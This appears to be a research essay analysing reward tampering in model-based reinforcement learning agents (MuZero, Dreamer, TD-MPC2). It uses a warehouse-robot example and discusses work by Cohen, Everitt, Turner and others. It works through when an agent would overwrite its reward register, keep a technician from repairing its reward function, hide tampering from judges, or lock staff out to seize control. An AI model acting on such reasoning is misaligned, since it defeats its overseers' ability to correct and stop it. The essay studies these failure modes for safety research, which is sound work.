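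The scoring rule therefore determines which plans look good. Suppose the robot has an accurate world model and compares three plans that would each put a 1 in the register for ten steps.

| Plan | Forecast of the register's number | Present program applied to predicted pictures | Present standard applied to beliefs about the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shelf full | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hang up the photograph, leave the shelf bare | 10 | 10 | 0 |
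| Overwrite the register, leave the shelf bare | 10 | 0 | 0 |

### From a given function to a learned one

Nobody can write down a reward function for most useful tasks, so the proposal matters in practice only if it still works when the reward function is learned. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) suggested training a reward model, a network that learns from people's feedback how good an outcome is and then supplies the agent's rewards. An agent that plans can use the current reward model in its search to score predicted outcomes. They argue that such an agent has no incentive to change its reward function or to manipulate the register that holds the reward.

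An agent might attack four parts of the process: the feedback, the observation that goes into the reward model, the code that computes the reward, and the register that stores it. Scoring plans with the current reward model removes the gain from attacking the code or the register, but not the gain from a false observation. Whether the agent would corrupt the feedback depends on whether it plans around later versions of its reward model, as a time-inconsistency-considering (TI-considering) agent does.

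An agent with no interest in changing its reward model can also exploit the model's errors. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score under the reward model rose while its actual game score fell sharply. They recommend continuing to collect feedback during training so that people can correct such errors. A planner also needs a reward model that is accurate about situations the planner has never visited.

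### Whether MuZero and Dreamer qualify

A MuZero-like robot might at first seem to have both protections, a fixed reward function and one that applies to beliefs. MuZero uses the same reward head, with the same weights, throughout a search, and Dreamer does the same throughout an imagined rollout. If the robot imagines overwriting the register, the imagined event doesn't change the weights that score the next latent state. The heads also take latent states as input, not images, and Everitt and colleagues cite MuZero's internal state as an example of a belief state.

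However, Everitt and colleagues' pseudo-code for an ordinary reward maximiser has the same form. That agent uses a predictive model to forecast its rewards under each policy, then chooses the policy with the largest total. Its model also stays fixed while it plans, so the two designs differ in the quantity that the head has learned to output, not in whether the weights are fixed.

A reward head that encodes a fixed objective outputs R(Sₜ; Θₖ), the present reward function's score for a future state. A head that forecasts the reward signal outputs the expected value of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), the score under whatever function is in force at time t. If the latent state contains the information that someone has changed the function, the forecast reflects the change. The two quantities are equal on any data in which the function never changed, so it is impossible to tell from such data which one a head has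 learned. Where they differ, the training losses of MuZero, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 favour the forecast, because the reward head's target is the recorded reward.

Suppose the shelf was bare at 100 moments in the robot's experience, and at five of them the register read 1 because the robot had bumped the keyboard. If the latent state doesn't distinguish those five from the rest, the reward head's best prediction is the average, 0.05, for all 100. If it does, the head can predict 1 for the five and 0 for the other 95. A head that encoded the original objective would output 0 every time, and the loss would count five of those outputs as errors. A better world model thus raises the forecast for an overwritten register, which is the opposite of what happens when an agent scores plans with its present program.

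A forecasting head can give a robot an incentive to protect a faulty reward function, even if the robot has never tampered with anything. Suppose the scoring program checks only the front row, and the robot averages 0.8 per step by exploiting this. After a technician repairs the program, the average falls to 0.3. With γ = 0.9, the expected return drops from 8 to 3. After several such repairs, the robot's value head can learn from recorded rewards that reward falls after the technician arrives. The search would then favour keeping the technician out. A TI-ignoring agent that scored its plans with the faulty program would still exploit the fault, but it would not count the repair as a loss.

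Dreamer 4 comes closer to having a fixed objective, because its reward head stays frozen while the policy improves, so tampered rewards can't change it later. Freezing the head prevents it from learning to predict high reward for tampering, but doesn't determine what it predicts for tampered states missing from its training data.

An agent that treats reward as evidence can keep learning without turning its objective into a forecast of reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that uses the reward signal to infer a hidden, true utility function. Dewey's agents can learn in a similar way. As the post *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent's probability distribution over utility functions determines in advance which observations may change its estimate, so the update is "an abstract process, not a physical one". If the robot knows that a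 bump on the keyboard produced a 1, it can conclude that the 1 is not evidence about the shelf. MuZero's loss has no step for this inference, so a recorded 1 becomes a training target of 1 whatever caused it.

Treating reward as evidence is difficult because somebody has to specify how the evidence relates to the true objective. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn this relation from data alone. A designer might assume that feedback comes from a roughly rational user, but that assumption doesn't describe feedback the agent has corrupted. Demski and Garrabrant also describe decoupled reinforcement learning, in which feedback about a state comes from some other state, so an agent can learn correct values even when some of the feedback is corrupt. They add that even an agent that correctly located the objective in people's preferences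 might give people a drug that made them want only the drug, since those preferences would be easier to satisfy.

### Cohen's objection

Michael Cohen, who argues that advanced agents would run experiments to find out where their reward comes from, thinks this analysis addresses the wrong problem. In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he calls function tampering a "phantom" problem for model-based agents. If the designers give the agent its reward function, the agent doesn't need to model it. An agent that doesn't model the function doesn't know that its actions could change it, so it won't try to.

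This is right about an agent that is given its reward function, and Everitt and colleagues would agree that such an agent gains nothing by altering it. But their ordinary reward maximiser is also model-based, and it models the reward it will receive. MuZero and Dreamer are in the same position, since they aren't given a reward function and have to learn one from the signal. Cohen's essay supports this reading. He argues that when an agent doesn't know its reward function, asking what the function is amounts to asking how to manipulate the world to get reward, and one possible answer is that reward comes from pressing a certain button in a certain office. For these planners, an accurate forecast of reward would also cover function tampering.

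Cohen also raises a stronger objection to the formal definition. Suppose the robot's observation includes the reward, so that it receives both a picture and the register's number, and its reward function is a fixed one that reads off the number. The robot then satisfies the definition of current-reward-function optimisation exactly, but it behaves like any other reward maximiser, and overwriting the register now counts as input tampering. The definition therefore protects the register only if the function's input excludes it. A reward head could fail to meet this condition without anyone intending it, if the latent state tracks the register and the head learns to read it from there.

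That leaves input tampering, which Cohen considers the central problem. He expects a capable current-reward-function optimiser to create other agents that would gain power and supply it with the highest-scoring observations. He also argues that belief-based rewards are not a general solution because they require a known environment. The designers would have to build a perfect world model by hand, which they can't do.

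Everitt and colleagues state a weaker requirement. They allow further training to change the world model, and analyse the consequences, but they require the reward function to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. In their example of how this could fail, one model might represent 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still interpreted the numbers in the old way would then encourage the opposite behaviour. They hold that beliefs are interpretable at least in principle, provided the agent doesn't interfere with its world model. But nobody has labelled the numbers in MuZero's or Dreamer's latent states, so the designers may not know the model well enough to write a reward function for it, which is a weaker version of Cohen's objection.

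Hibbard gives the best reply to Cohen, although he didn't write it as one. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he grants that his proposal needs an accurate model of the environment, but observes that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in much simpler ways first. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself trying to dry his hair. By the same reasoning, a robot that couldn't tell a photograph from a shelf would probably be too incompetent to lock the staff out of the computer room. If an agent's model were accurate enough to make it dangerous, its beliefs would also be a sounder basis for reward.

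This addresses the need for a perfect, handmade model well, but it helps less with a learned reward head, which can give the wrong score to an accurate belief. If a MuZero-like robot has learned from experience that the register reads 1 whenever the photograph is up, its world model can represent the bare shelf accurately while its reward head outputs 1, which correctly predicts the register.

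## Formal theory: untampered reward data fit two explanations of reward

A reward head can learn what the register reads after the robot hangs up a photograph only if the robot has done so before. If the robot has only carried boxes, its data don't determine what the reward depends on. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would notice this ambiguity, run an experiment to resolve it, and learn from the result that tampering increases its reward.

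### The distal and proximal hypotheses

The distal hypothesis, which the designers want the robot to learn, is that reward depends on the state of the shelf. The proximal hypothesis is that reward depends on the number in the register. A robot that plans with the distal hypothesis fills the shelf, while one that plans with the proximal hypothesis has a reason to go to the keyboard.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The box is never wrong, so the designers have measured exactly what they care about. The agent's experience still fits two explanations, that reward equals the number on the box and that it equals the number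 the camera sees. Cohen therefore dislikes the term "specification gaming", which implies that a more careful specification would prevent the problem.

Bayes' rule shows why more data of the same kind doesn't help distinguish the two hypotheses. After each observation, a Bayesian agent multiplies its odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that observation. While nobody tampers, the shelf and the register match, so both hypotheses give the same probability to any given reading and the ratio is 1. A robot that starts with odds of 10 to 1 against the proximal hypothesis still has those odds after a million readings.

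### The six assumptions

Cohen restates the argument's assumptions in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. For each assumption, he describes agents that would not satisfy it, in the essay or the interview.

| Assumption | What it contributes | An agent that falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | The agent thinks of the proximal hypothesis | A narrow specialist that does well without asking where reward comes from |
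| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them | It runs a test when the test is worth the cost | A pessimist that expects the worst plausible result from anything new |
| 3. It has no large bias against the proximal hypothesis | The hypothesis is probable enough to justify a test | A chess player that has only ever seen chessboards |
| 4. A test costs little, whichever hypothesis is true | The threshold for testing is low | An agent with a short horizon, or one that has stopped learning |
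| 5. If no theoretical argument could rule an achievement out, an agent with enough kinds of action can probably manage it | Some way to take lasting control of the reward exists | An agent sealed in a room with its operator until the episode ends |
| 6. It can probably beat a weaker player at any game that it is possible to win | It overcomes the people who try to stop it | An agent of roughly human ability, about which Cohen makes no claim |

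The first four assumptions imply that the agent would test the two hypotheses and plan with the proximal one. Together with the last two, they imply that it would take control of the reward-providing process despite human opposition.

### When a test pays

The robot can test the hypotheses by typing a 1 into the register while the shelf is bare. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0, and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1. Suppose the test takes three steps, during which the robot earns nothing. As before, honest work averages 0.3 per step and γ = 0.99, so honest work is worth 30 in total. For simplicity, suppose also that the staff never intervene.

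If the distal hypothesis is true, the robot goes back to its boxes after the test. It has lost 30 × (1 − 0.99³), or about 0.9, which rounds to 1. If the proximal hypothesis is true, the robot can keep a 1 in the register from then on. That is worth 0.99³ × 100, or about 97, which is 67 more than honest work. If *p* is the probability of the proximal hypothesis, then

expected gain from testing = 67*p* − 1 × (1 − *p*)

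At odds of 10 to 1 against the proximal hypothesis, *p* is 1/11 and the expected gain from the test is 5.2, so the robot runs it. At 1000 to 1, *p* is 1/1001 and the robot expects to lose 0.93 by testing, so it carries on with its boxes. The expected gain is zero at 67 to 1. In the interview, Cohen describes a more extreme case, in which testing makes no sense because the agent considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards.

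The threshold depends on the discount factor γ, because a robot that looks further ahead has more time to benefit from what it learns. With γ = 0.9, the robot would test only at odds shorter than about 5 to 1. With γ = 0.997, the value that DreamerV3 uses, it would test even at odds of more than 200 to 1.

Suppose the robot does run the test and receives a 1. To allow for equipment faults, let each hypothesis give a 1% probability to a reading it doesn't predict. The 1 has a probability of 0.99 under the proximal hypothesis and 0.01 under the distal one, a ratio of 99. Odds of 10 to 1 against the proximal hypothesis become about 10 to 1 in its favour, and a second test with the same result makes them about 1000 to 1.

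The robot with odds of 1000 to 1 against would never choose to run this test, but it might bump the keyboard while carrying a box. If a 1 appeared over a bare shelf, the accident would give the robot the same evidence as the test. Its odds would fall to about 10 to 1 against, which would make a deliberate test worthwhile. A strong prior against the proximal hypothesis therefore protects the designers only as long as the robot has no accidents of this kind, or fails to notice them.

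### Why a successful test favours the proximal hypothesis

The test separates the two hypotheses by changing the register so that it no longer matches the shelf. The robot then receives the number in the register, not the reward that the designers would have wanted to give. Any experiment that breaks the link between shelf and register must therefore count against the distal hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues make the general point by distinguishing a message from what it refers to. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied its designers, and "no observation can refute that".

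An experiment can still rule out a particular proximal hypothesis. If the robot types a 1 into the wrong computer and nothing happens, it learns that its reward doesn't come from that computer. But this doesn't show that reward comes from the shelf, since the right computer may be in the next room.

One of the podcast's hosts suggested that designers could show the agent some spoofed readings during training and tell it that they don't count. Cohen replied that the designers need some signal for this, such as a button that marks a reward as false. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "reward is the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which fits the data as well as before but is slightly more complicated, while the distal hypothesis hasn't changed. Cohen thinks designers might be able to repeat this until the agent no longer takes the proximal hypothesis seriously,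 and he wants researchers to find out whether they can. In the meantime, an agent that believed the amended hypothesis would have a reason to keep people away from the button.

Other kinds of feedback run into the same difficulty. For example, designers could also tell an agent what reward it would have received for actions it didn't take. But the people judging these actions would have to rely on a record of actions and observations, which could mislead them. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* describes a case in which the agent covertly sets up other programs that keep its observations looking normal, so the judges would approve. The agent could then learn that an outcome is good to the extent that a person who saw only the record would think so, which is another proximal hypothesis.

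Designers could instead build the distal hypothesis into the agent, much as value learners treat reward only as evidence about a hidden objective. Slides by de Font Reaulx describe such a formalism, with standard reinforcement learning as a special case. If every objective the designers permit is about the shelf, the robot can't conclude from a 1 it typed itself that the register is what matters. The designers still have to specify those objectives and how reward depends on them.

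### How large a bias is needed

The outcome in the worked example depends on whether the prior odds are closer to 10 to 1 or to 1000 to 1. The third assumption is about these odds, and Cohen accepts that it fails for some agents. For an agent that has only played chess, the distal hypothesis is that the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward. The proximal hypothesis must also include a planet, a computer that simulates the game, and a memory cell that records the result. Cohen expects such an agent to be hugely biased towards the distal hypothesis, which is simpler. The agent would also struggle to test which hypothesis is right, because it can only move pieces.

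He argues that an agent doing economically useful work, by contrast, must already understand cameras, computers and the people who run them, so the proximal hypothesis adds little to what it has to represent. He also expects advanced agents to start from pretrained world models, which would contain much of this knowledge before the agent received any reward. Finally, he considers it dogmatic to dismiss, without evidence, a hypothesis that a person would find reasonable. An agent that did this with the proximal hypothesis would probably do it with others too, and would be less competent as a result.

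This argument becomes more exact if each extra bit needed to write down a hypothesis halves its prior probability, which is a standard way of setting prior odds. Odds of 67 to 1 then correspond to about six bits, and odds of 1000 to 1 to about ten. A robot whose world model already contains the register might need only a few bits to name it in place of the shelf, but a robot whose model contains only boxes and shelf space would need far more, because it would have to describe the computer from scratch. A longer horizon would hardly help the second robot. At one reward a minute, a robot with a γ of 0.999999 has a horizon of roughly two years and would run the three-step test at odds of up to about 700,000 to 1, which is still only about 19 bits.

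By this reasoning, Cohen is right about both of his cases, but a wide range of agents falls between them. An agent can work in the real world without modelling the equipment that scores it, and a robot arm that sorts parcels may have no more use for modelling the register than a chess program has. The argument applies only if the agent's work involves the reward-providing process or something much like it. Cohen treats the assumption as uncertain. He gives a 25% chance that it fails for at least 35% of extremely advanced agents, and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90%. These figures are personal judgements, chosen to be generous to optimists, so they are weak evidence of how often the assumption will fail.

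### Trained networks hold no posterior

The Bayesian robot keeps both hypotheses and a probability for each. MuZero and Dreamer keep a single set of weights, which gives one prediction for each latent state. MuZero's reward head assigns probabilities to many possible rewards, but not to the hypotheses. If it gives a 9% probability to a reward of 1, the output doesn't show whether the register malfunctions 9% of the time or the proximal hypothesis has a 9% chance of being true.

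This difference affects what the robot does. Suppose a reward head had somehow arrived at the average prediction of the Bayesian robot with odds of 10 to 1. It would predict a reward of 1/11, or about 0.09, for each step with a typed-in 1 over a bare shelf. Honest work brings 0.3 per step, so MuZero would not choose the keyboard. The Bayesian robot, with the same probabilities, expects to gain 5.2 by trying it, because it can look at the result and go back to the boxes if the reward is 0. MuZero's search can't represent this option, because the weights stay fixed during the search and an imagined reward is just the head's own prediction.

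DreamerV3 comes somewhat closer. Its imagined latent states are random samples, and its running memory could in principle record the result of an imagined test, so the actor could learn to try something and respond to the outcome. But the world model would have to learn from experience that such tests sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and a robot that has only carried boxes lacks that experience.

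Both agents sometimes take unusual actions because they pick some actions at random, but they don't choose these actions to find out what causes reward. So by default neither agent satisfies the second assumption, and a trained network's architecture and training determine which of the two explanations it learns. Only experiments with trained predictors can show which one that is.

Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a network settles on the wrong explanation. In the example from Hear This Idea, an agent earns reward for reaching a star that is always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learns to go right. Cohen says that if a rational agent then found the star on the left, it would try whichever explanation it thought more likely and correct itself at once if no reward came. He expects agents that can't do this to be limited in what they can achieve. That may be true,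 but the second assumption is then a prediction about future agents, and more capable versions of MuZero or Dreamer may or may not meet it.

Two common additions would bring these agents closer to the Bayesian one. The first is an ensemble, in which several reward heads learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Suppose that an ensemble has eleven heads, and that ten predict 0 for the typed-in 1 while one predicts 1. Their average is 0.09, and their standard deviation, a measure of disagreement, is 0.29. An agent that adds the standard deviation to the average scores the keyboard at 0.38 per step and prefers it to honest work. An agent that uses the lowest prediction scores it at 0 and avoids it. Cohen has designed a similarly cautious theoretical agent, which judges each plan by the worst outcome among the models it still finds plausible, and he cites it as an exception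 to his second assumption. An ensemble therefore makes tests more likely only if the designers have the agent seek out disagreement. Even then, the heads share an architecture and data, so they could all be wrong in the same way and leave no disagreement to seek.

The second addition is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching situations that are new or that the world model predicts badly. With this bonus, the robot might type on the keyboard simply because it never had before. It would need no hypothesis about the register, and it would investigate the fire extinguisher just as readily. But if a 1 appeared, an online update would raise the head's prediction for that situation, much as it would after an accident. The bonus would thus give the robot the experience that the Bayesian robot gets by design. Neither addition has this effect on an agent that has stopped learning, such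 as a finished Dreamer 4 agent.

### The objection that agents don't seek reward

Turner and Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, deny that an agent that knows what causes its reward will therefore want reward. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward over finishing its task when it can have only one of them. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Training has strengthened the decisions that lead to clean floors. If the robot later works out what the button does, it can also work out that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and leave the floors dirty, which is a bad plan given the aims it already has. The warehouse robot could likewise be certain of the proximal hypothesis and go on filling the shelf.

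Turner and Cohen both start from the fact that, in untampered data, anything that selects for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward, such as a full shelf. Turner concludes that training gives no special advantage to agents that pursue reward itself, while Cohen concludes that an agent able to see the ambiguity would investigate it. Even if Turner is right, the designers may not be safe. Pope remarks that a robot that doesn't pursue reward itself would probably still want control of the button, to stop anyone from training it to have different aims.

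Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the first few rounds of each game to find out what earns points and the rest to earn them. Cohen thinks this already amounts to forming and testing hypotheses about the origin of reward. His critics answered that people start new games with expectations about what counts as success and then adjust them. Cohen considers this the same process he had described, as long as the score measures success. He adds that an agent that had found the method useful in games would try it elsewhere.

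The example shows that some tasks require an agent to learn its goal from observations while it works, but not that the agent would look for the origin of reward outside the game. If no move in any training game could affect the computer's memory, a hypothesis about that memory would never have helped, and training would have given the agent no reason to form one. MuZero's Atari networks also don't receive rewards as input, so between weight updates they can detect a change in reward only if it appears on the screen.

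Cohen has a better argument that doesn't rely on the word "reward". Suppose an assistant learns to treat the words "perfect, that's great" as a sign that it did its job well. It may have no concept of a reward signal, but those words still reach it through a microphone, and it could arrange for the microphone to pick them up. Any sign that an agent keeps using to learn its goal has to reach it physically, so there is always something to interfere with. This answers Turner when the agent is still learning its goal from such signs. The argument is weaker for an agent whose goal no longer changes, such as Turner's robot by the time it understands the button.

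The two sides also disagree about how to interpret human behaviour. Turner observes that most people don't devote their lives to stimulating their own reward circuits. Cohen answers that people aren't pure reinforcement learners, because evolution gave them many desires directly, such as sexual attraction, which begins before any experience could have rewarded it. Seth Herd, who has a background in the neuroscience of dopamine, takes a third view in an answer to the LessWrong question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. He thinks people do pursue reward when they plan, but do it badly. For example, someone might refuse a lifetime of perfect simulated experiences because they imagine their family's grief so vividly that it outweighs everything else. Herd expects capable agents that plan with a world model to pursue reward more accurately than people do, though he says his case is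 theoretical. Because the same behaviour has three competing explanations, it doesn't favour either side by much.

People are also poor at maximising the number of their descendants, although evolution selected them for it. Cohen attributes this to evolution being slow and working only through real lives. Evolution has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a world model could simulate a world with sperm banks and adjust the policy in advance. Dreamer's training in imagination works similarly. However, the comparison assumes that the simulation counts descendants correctly. Dreamer relies on its reward head to score simulated outcomes, and a reward head that has never been trained on a typed-in 1 may predict zero reward for it.

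Much of the disagreement about whether agents want reward does not apply to MuZero and Dreamer. In 2023 Turner added a note to his essay saying that it addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it receives and use no world model. In a planner, predicted reward is part of the score used to choose between plans. If training had built the proximal hypothesis into the reward and value heads, the search would favour the keyboard as soon as it considered that option, and the robot would need no further desire for reward. If training had built in the distal hypothesis, the same search would favour the shelf, and nothing in MuZero's algorithm would prompt the robot to check which hypothesis was correct.

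## Formal theory: planning horizon, model error and the step from tampering to seizure

Suppose the warehouse robot has learned the proximal hypothesis in training, its heads score an overwritten register highly, and its search finds a plan that uses the keyboard. The robot will then tamper. Whether it also has a reason to lock the door afterwards depends on how much of the future its score covers.

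Let the overwritten register give 1 per step, and let the staff have a 1% chance at each step of switching the robot off for good. With γ = 0.997, unguarded tampering is worth

1 / (1 − 0.997 × 0.99) ≈ 77

If the robot could remove the risk entirely, tampering would be worth 1 / (1 − 0.997), or about 333. It could spend up to 487 steps securing the room without any reward and still gain more than by tampering without securing it, if it ran no risk during those steps. If the staff had the same 1% chance of stopping it during the preparations, the limit would be 112 steps.

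If the discount stays the same but the robot counts only the first 15 rewards, unguarded tampering is worth 13.7 and guarded tampering 14.7. Spending one step on preparation loses about as much reward as the protection adds, so a robot that needed more than one step to lock the door would enter its reward of 1 without locking it.

### What the value head would have to get right

MuZero, Dreamer and TD-MPC2 each have a value head that estimates the reward after the rollout ends. If that estimate is correct, a 15-step rollout recovers the full figures of 77 and 333, and more than 255 points of the 256-point difference come from the value head.

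The robot will therefore lock the door only if its value head rates a latent state with an overwritten register and a locked door well above one with an overwritten register and an open door. The robot has never been in either state. If nobody switched it off during training, the value head may output 333 for both, and the robot then tampers with the register but does not lock the door. If the head outputs 0 for both, the robot goes on filling shelves. In present designs, seizure depends on the value head being accurate about states the robot has never visited.

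However, the value head only has to produce the right order and a large enough gap, and it could do so by chance. If the robot worked faster on days when nobody else was in the room, the value head may have learned to rate closed, empty rooms highly, and that high rating could carry over to a room with an overwritten register.

Value heads make sizeable errors even on the tasks they train on. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that value heads in planners like TD-MPC2 persistently overestimate value. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the planner, which collects the data, and the policy network, whose value the head learns.

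Cohen lists a short planning horizon as one of the remedies in the Hear This Idea interview. But he also describes reinforcement learning as the method for pursuing long-term goals, and a short horizon limits an agent's ability to pursue them. He says that an agent that cares only about its next reward is close to ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict labels.

### How model error grows with the horizon

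A longer horizon also requires a more accurate world model. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a model's errors can distort the value of a policy. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let ε_R be the largest error in predicted reward, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next state. The error in any policy's value is then at most

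ε_R / (1 − γ) + γδ / (1 − γ)²

The horizon 1/(1 − γ) multiplies the reward error once and the transition error twice, because a wrong transition can lose all the reward that would have followed. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason some methods keep imagined rollouts below about ten steps.

With perfect reward predictions and δ = 1%, the bound is 0.9 at γ = 0.9, where the largest possible return is 10. At γ = 0.997 it is 1,108, more than three times the largest possible return. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain this absurd result. The usual proof lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They instead track the share on which the model and reality still agree, which falls by at most a factor of 1 − δ per step, and obtain

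1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) constructs a pair of environments that reaches this bound, so no smaller bound is possible. It concludes that improvements must now come from how designers train the model.

For δ = 1% and γ = 0.997, the new bound is 256, which is also what the robot gains by guarding the register. The figures match because, as Lobel and Parr point out, a transition error can act like extra discounting, with an added chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward. If the robot's model omits the 1% chance that the staff will intervene, the robot values unguarded tampering at 333 and sees no reason to lock the door. The robot may also spend hundreds of steps on unnecessary guarding if its model predicts a 1% danger that doesn't exist.

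The lemma offers little reassurance about tampering, because both errors are maxima over every state, including those the robot has never visited. If the reward head is wrong by 1 in those states, the bound rises to 333, which is too large to rule anything out. Other versions measure the model's error on the training data, but they add a term for the difference between the policy under evaluation and the one that collected the data. That term would be large here, because typing at the keyboard is very different from carrying boxes.

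### Plans in the wrong order

An error in value does no harm if it affects every plan equally, since a planner only compares plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines exploitation as a reversed ranking. Let T be the real environment, T′ the world model, and J the expected return of a policy. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

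A two-state example from one of the paper's proofs applies to the warehouse. Suppose the robot has overwritten the register and can guard either the door or the network connection. In reality, the staff come only through the door, with a 1% chance per step if the robot leaves it unguarded. In the robot's model, they come only over the network, with the same chance per step if the connection is unguarded.

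| The robot guards | Actual return | Return the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The door | 333 | 77 |
| The network | 77 | 333 |

The planner guards the network, and after about 100 steps on average someone switches the robot off. The robot gets 256 less reward because of this choice, even though the model was never wrong by more than 1% about any single step.

The paper's main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains some policy together with all those whose action probabilities differ slightly from it. On such a set, a model that doesn't reproduce the true ranking exactly must rank some pair of policies backwards, unless it gives every policy the same value. Apart from that case, a model can't be merely coarse, treating some policies as equal when they really differ but never reversing a pair. The proof compares the small change in policy that raises the true return fastest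 with the one that raises the model's return fastest. If these point in different directions, some other small change raises one return and lowers the other, which produces a reversed pair. If they agree everywhere, the two rankings are identical.

The theorem still holds if the set contains only near-optimal policies, so restricting a planner to good policies doesn't avoid the problem. But it doesn't establish the size of the reversal, which could be negligible, and it assumes a finite number of fully observed states. For a finite list of policies, nobody has found simple conditions that guarantee that a model has no reversals.

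*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also reduces exploitation to reward hacking, which it defines as the same kind of reversal between two reward functions in one environment. The new reward for each state and action is the discounted number of times π′ really visits it, minus the same count for π. In the warehouse example, this would reward the robot for guarding the network and also for being off. A robot with a perfect model and this reward would make the same bad choice as the robot with the faulty model, so the choice alone doesn't reveal whether an agent has the wrong model or the wrong objective. The reduction doesn't work in the other direction, because if reward depends only on the action and each policy always repeats a single action, no error about what happens next can change the ranking.

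### The safe horizon

Since small reversals matter little, the paper also defines a tolerance ε and asks when no reversal can exceed it on both sides. Using Lobel and Parr's bound, it proves that this holds whenever the horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ]

A simpler and stricter rule is to keep the horizon H below √(ε/δ). With a tolerance of one step's reward and δ = 1%, H is 11 steps (γ ≈ 0.91). At γ = 0.997, the same tolerance would let the model misplace at most about one part in 110,000 of the probability at any step.

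At a horizon of 11 steps, tampering under the 1% risk is worth 10 if unguarded and 11 if guarded, so guarding is worthwhile only if it takes less than one step. The safe horizon therefore ends at the point where guarding becomes worthwhile. In general, if a horizon is long enough to make removing a risk of a given size worthwhile, it is also long enough for a model error of that size to cause an equally large reversal.

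This is a worst case, and actual reversals can be much smaller. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives two exploitable examples at γ = 0.9 whose largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, although the bound allowed more than 8 in both. A robot with a long horizon could therefore have an imperfect model and still be right about the door. But nobody can usefully estimate δ for states the robot has never visited. If δ were 1 there, a tolerance of one step's reward would give a safe horizon of two steps.

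A far-sighted planner may therefore attempt a seizure that fails, or put great effort into pursuing a reward that exists only in its model. A failed attempt could still injure anyone in the room, though it would also reveal what the robot was trying to do. If engineers then restarted the robot and trained it on the recording, its value head would get the data about the door that it had lacked.

Searching harder doesn't remove the model's errors and can make their effects worse. Tian, Wen and Li ran planners on three published world models in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026), and carried out the best plan so far after every round of search. On a task of steering through a door in a wall, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted distance to the goal kept falling. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed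 on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved; in the other six, it failed on at most 8%. No score that Tian and colleagues computed from the model's predictions reliably separated the plans that failed from those that worked. These planners minimised the distance to a goal image instead of maximising a reward head's output, but a search over predicted rewards likewise selects for errors that make a plan look better than it is.

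Tian and colleagues added a small network that infers the actions from the predicted states, and they penalised plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones. This raised final success on the door task from 39% to 76%. Such a check would help remove tampering plans that work only in the model's mistaken predictions, but a plan whose results the model predicts correctly would pass. The check could even make a seizure attempt more likely to succeed.

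### Pessimistic planning and ensembles

Pessimistic planners avoid unfamiliar plans whether or not the predictions about them are correct. Most measure unfamiliarity by the disagreement within an ensemble of models or heads. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes MOPO, which lowers each imagined reward in proportion to the disagreement, and MOReL, which ends an imagined rollout once it leaves the region the data cover. *ELVIS* (2026) uses disagreement among value heads to decide how far to trust a rollout.

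*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) adds a penalty of this kind to TD-MPC2. At each imagined step, the planner subtracts the product of 0.01, the average of the value heads' predictions and the standard deviation of those predictions. Suppose all five heads predict 100 for honest work, while for the guarded register two predict 333 and three predict 0. The average for the register is 133, so a planner without the penalty would choose it. The standard deviation is 163, so the penalty at that state alone is about 217. This lowers the score to −84, and the robot keeps filling shelves.

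Pessimism also discourages good actions that are missing from the training data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a choice between two slot-machine arms. The training data cover only the first arm, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty always pulls that arm, however good the other one is. Similarly, a robot that avoids the register because it is unfamiliar will also avoid a better but unfamiliar way of stacking boxes. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found that, for a simulated walking robot, a stronger penalty narrowed the gap between the imagined return and the return in the simulator but also lowered the imagined reward.

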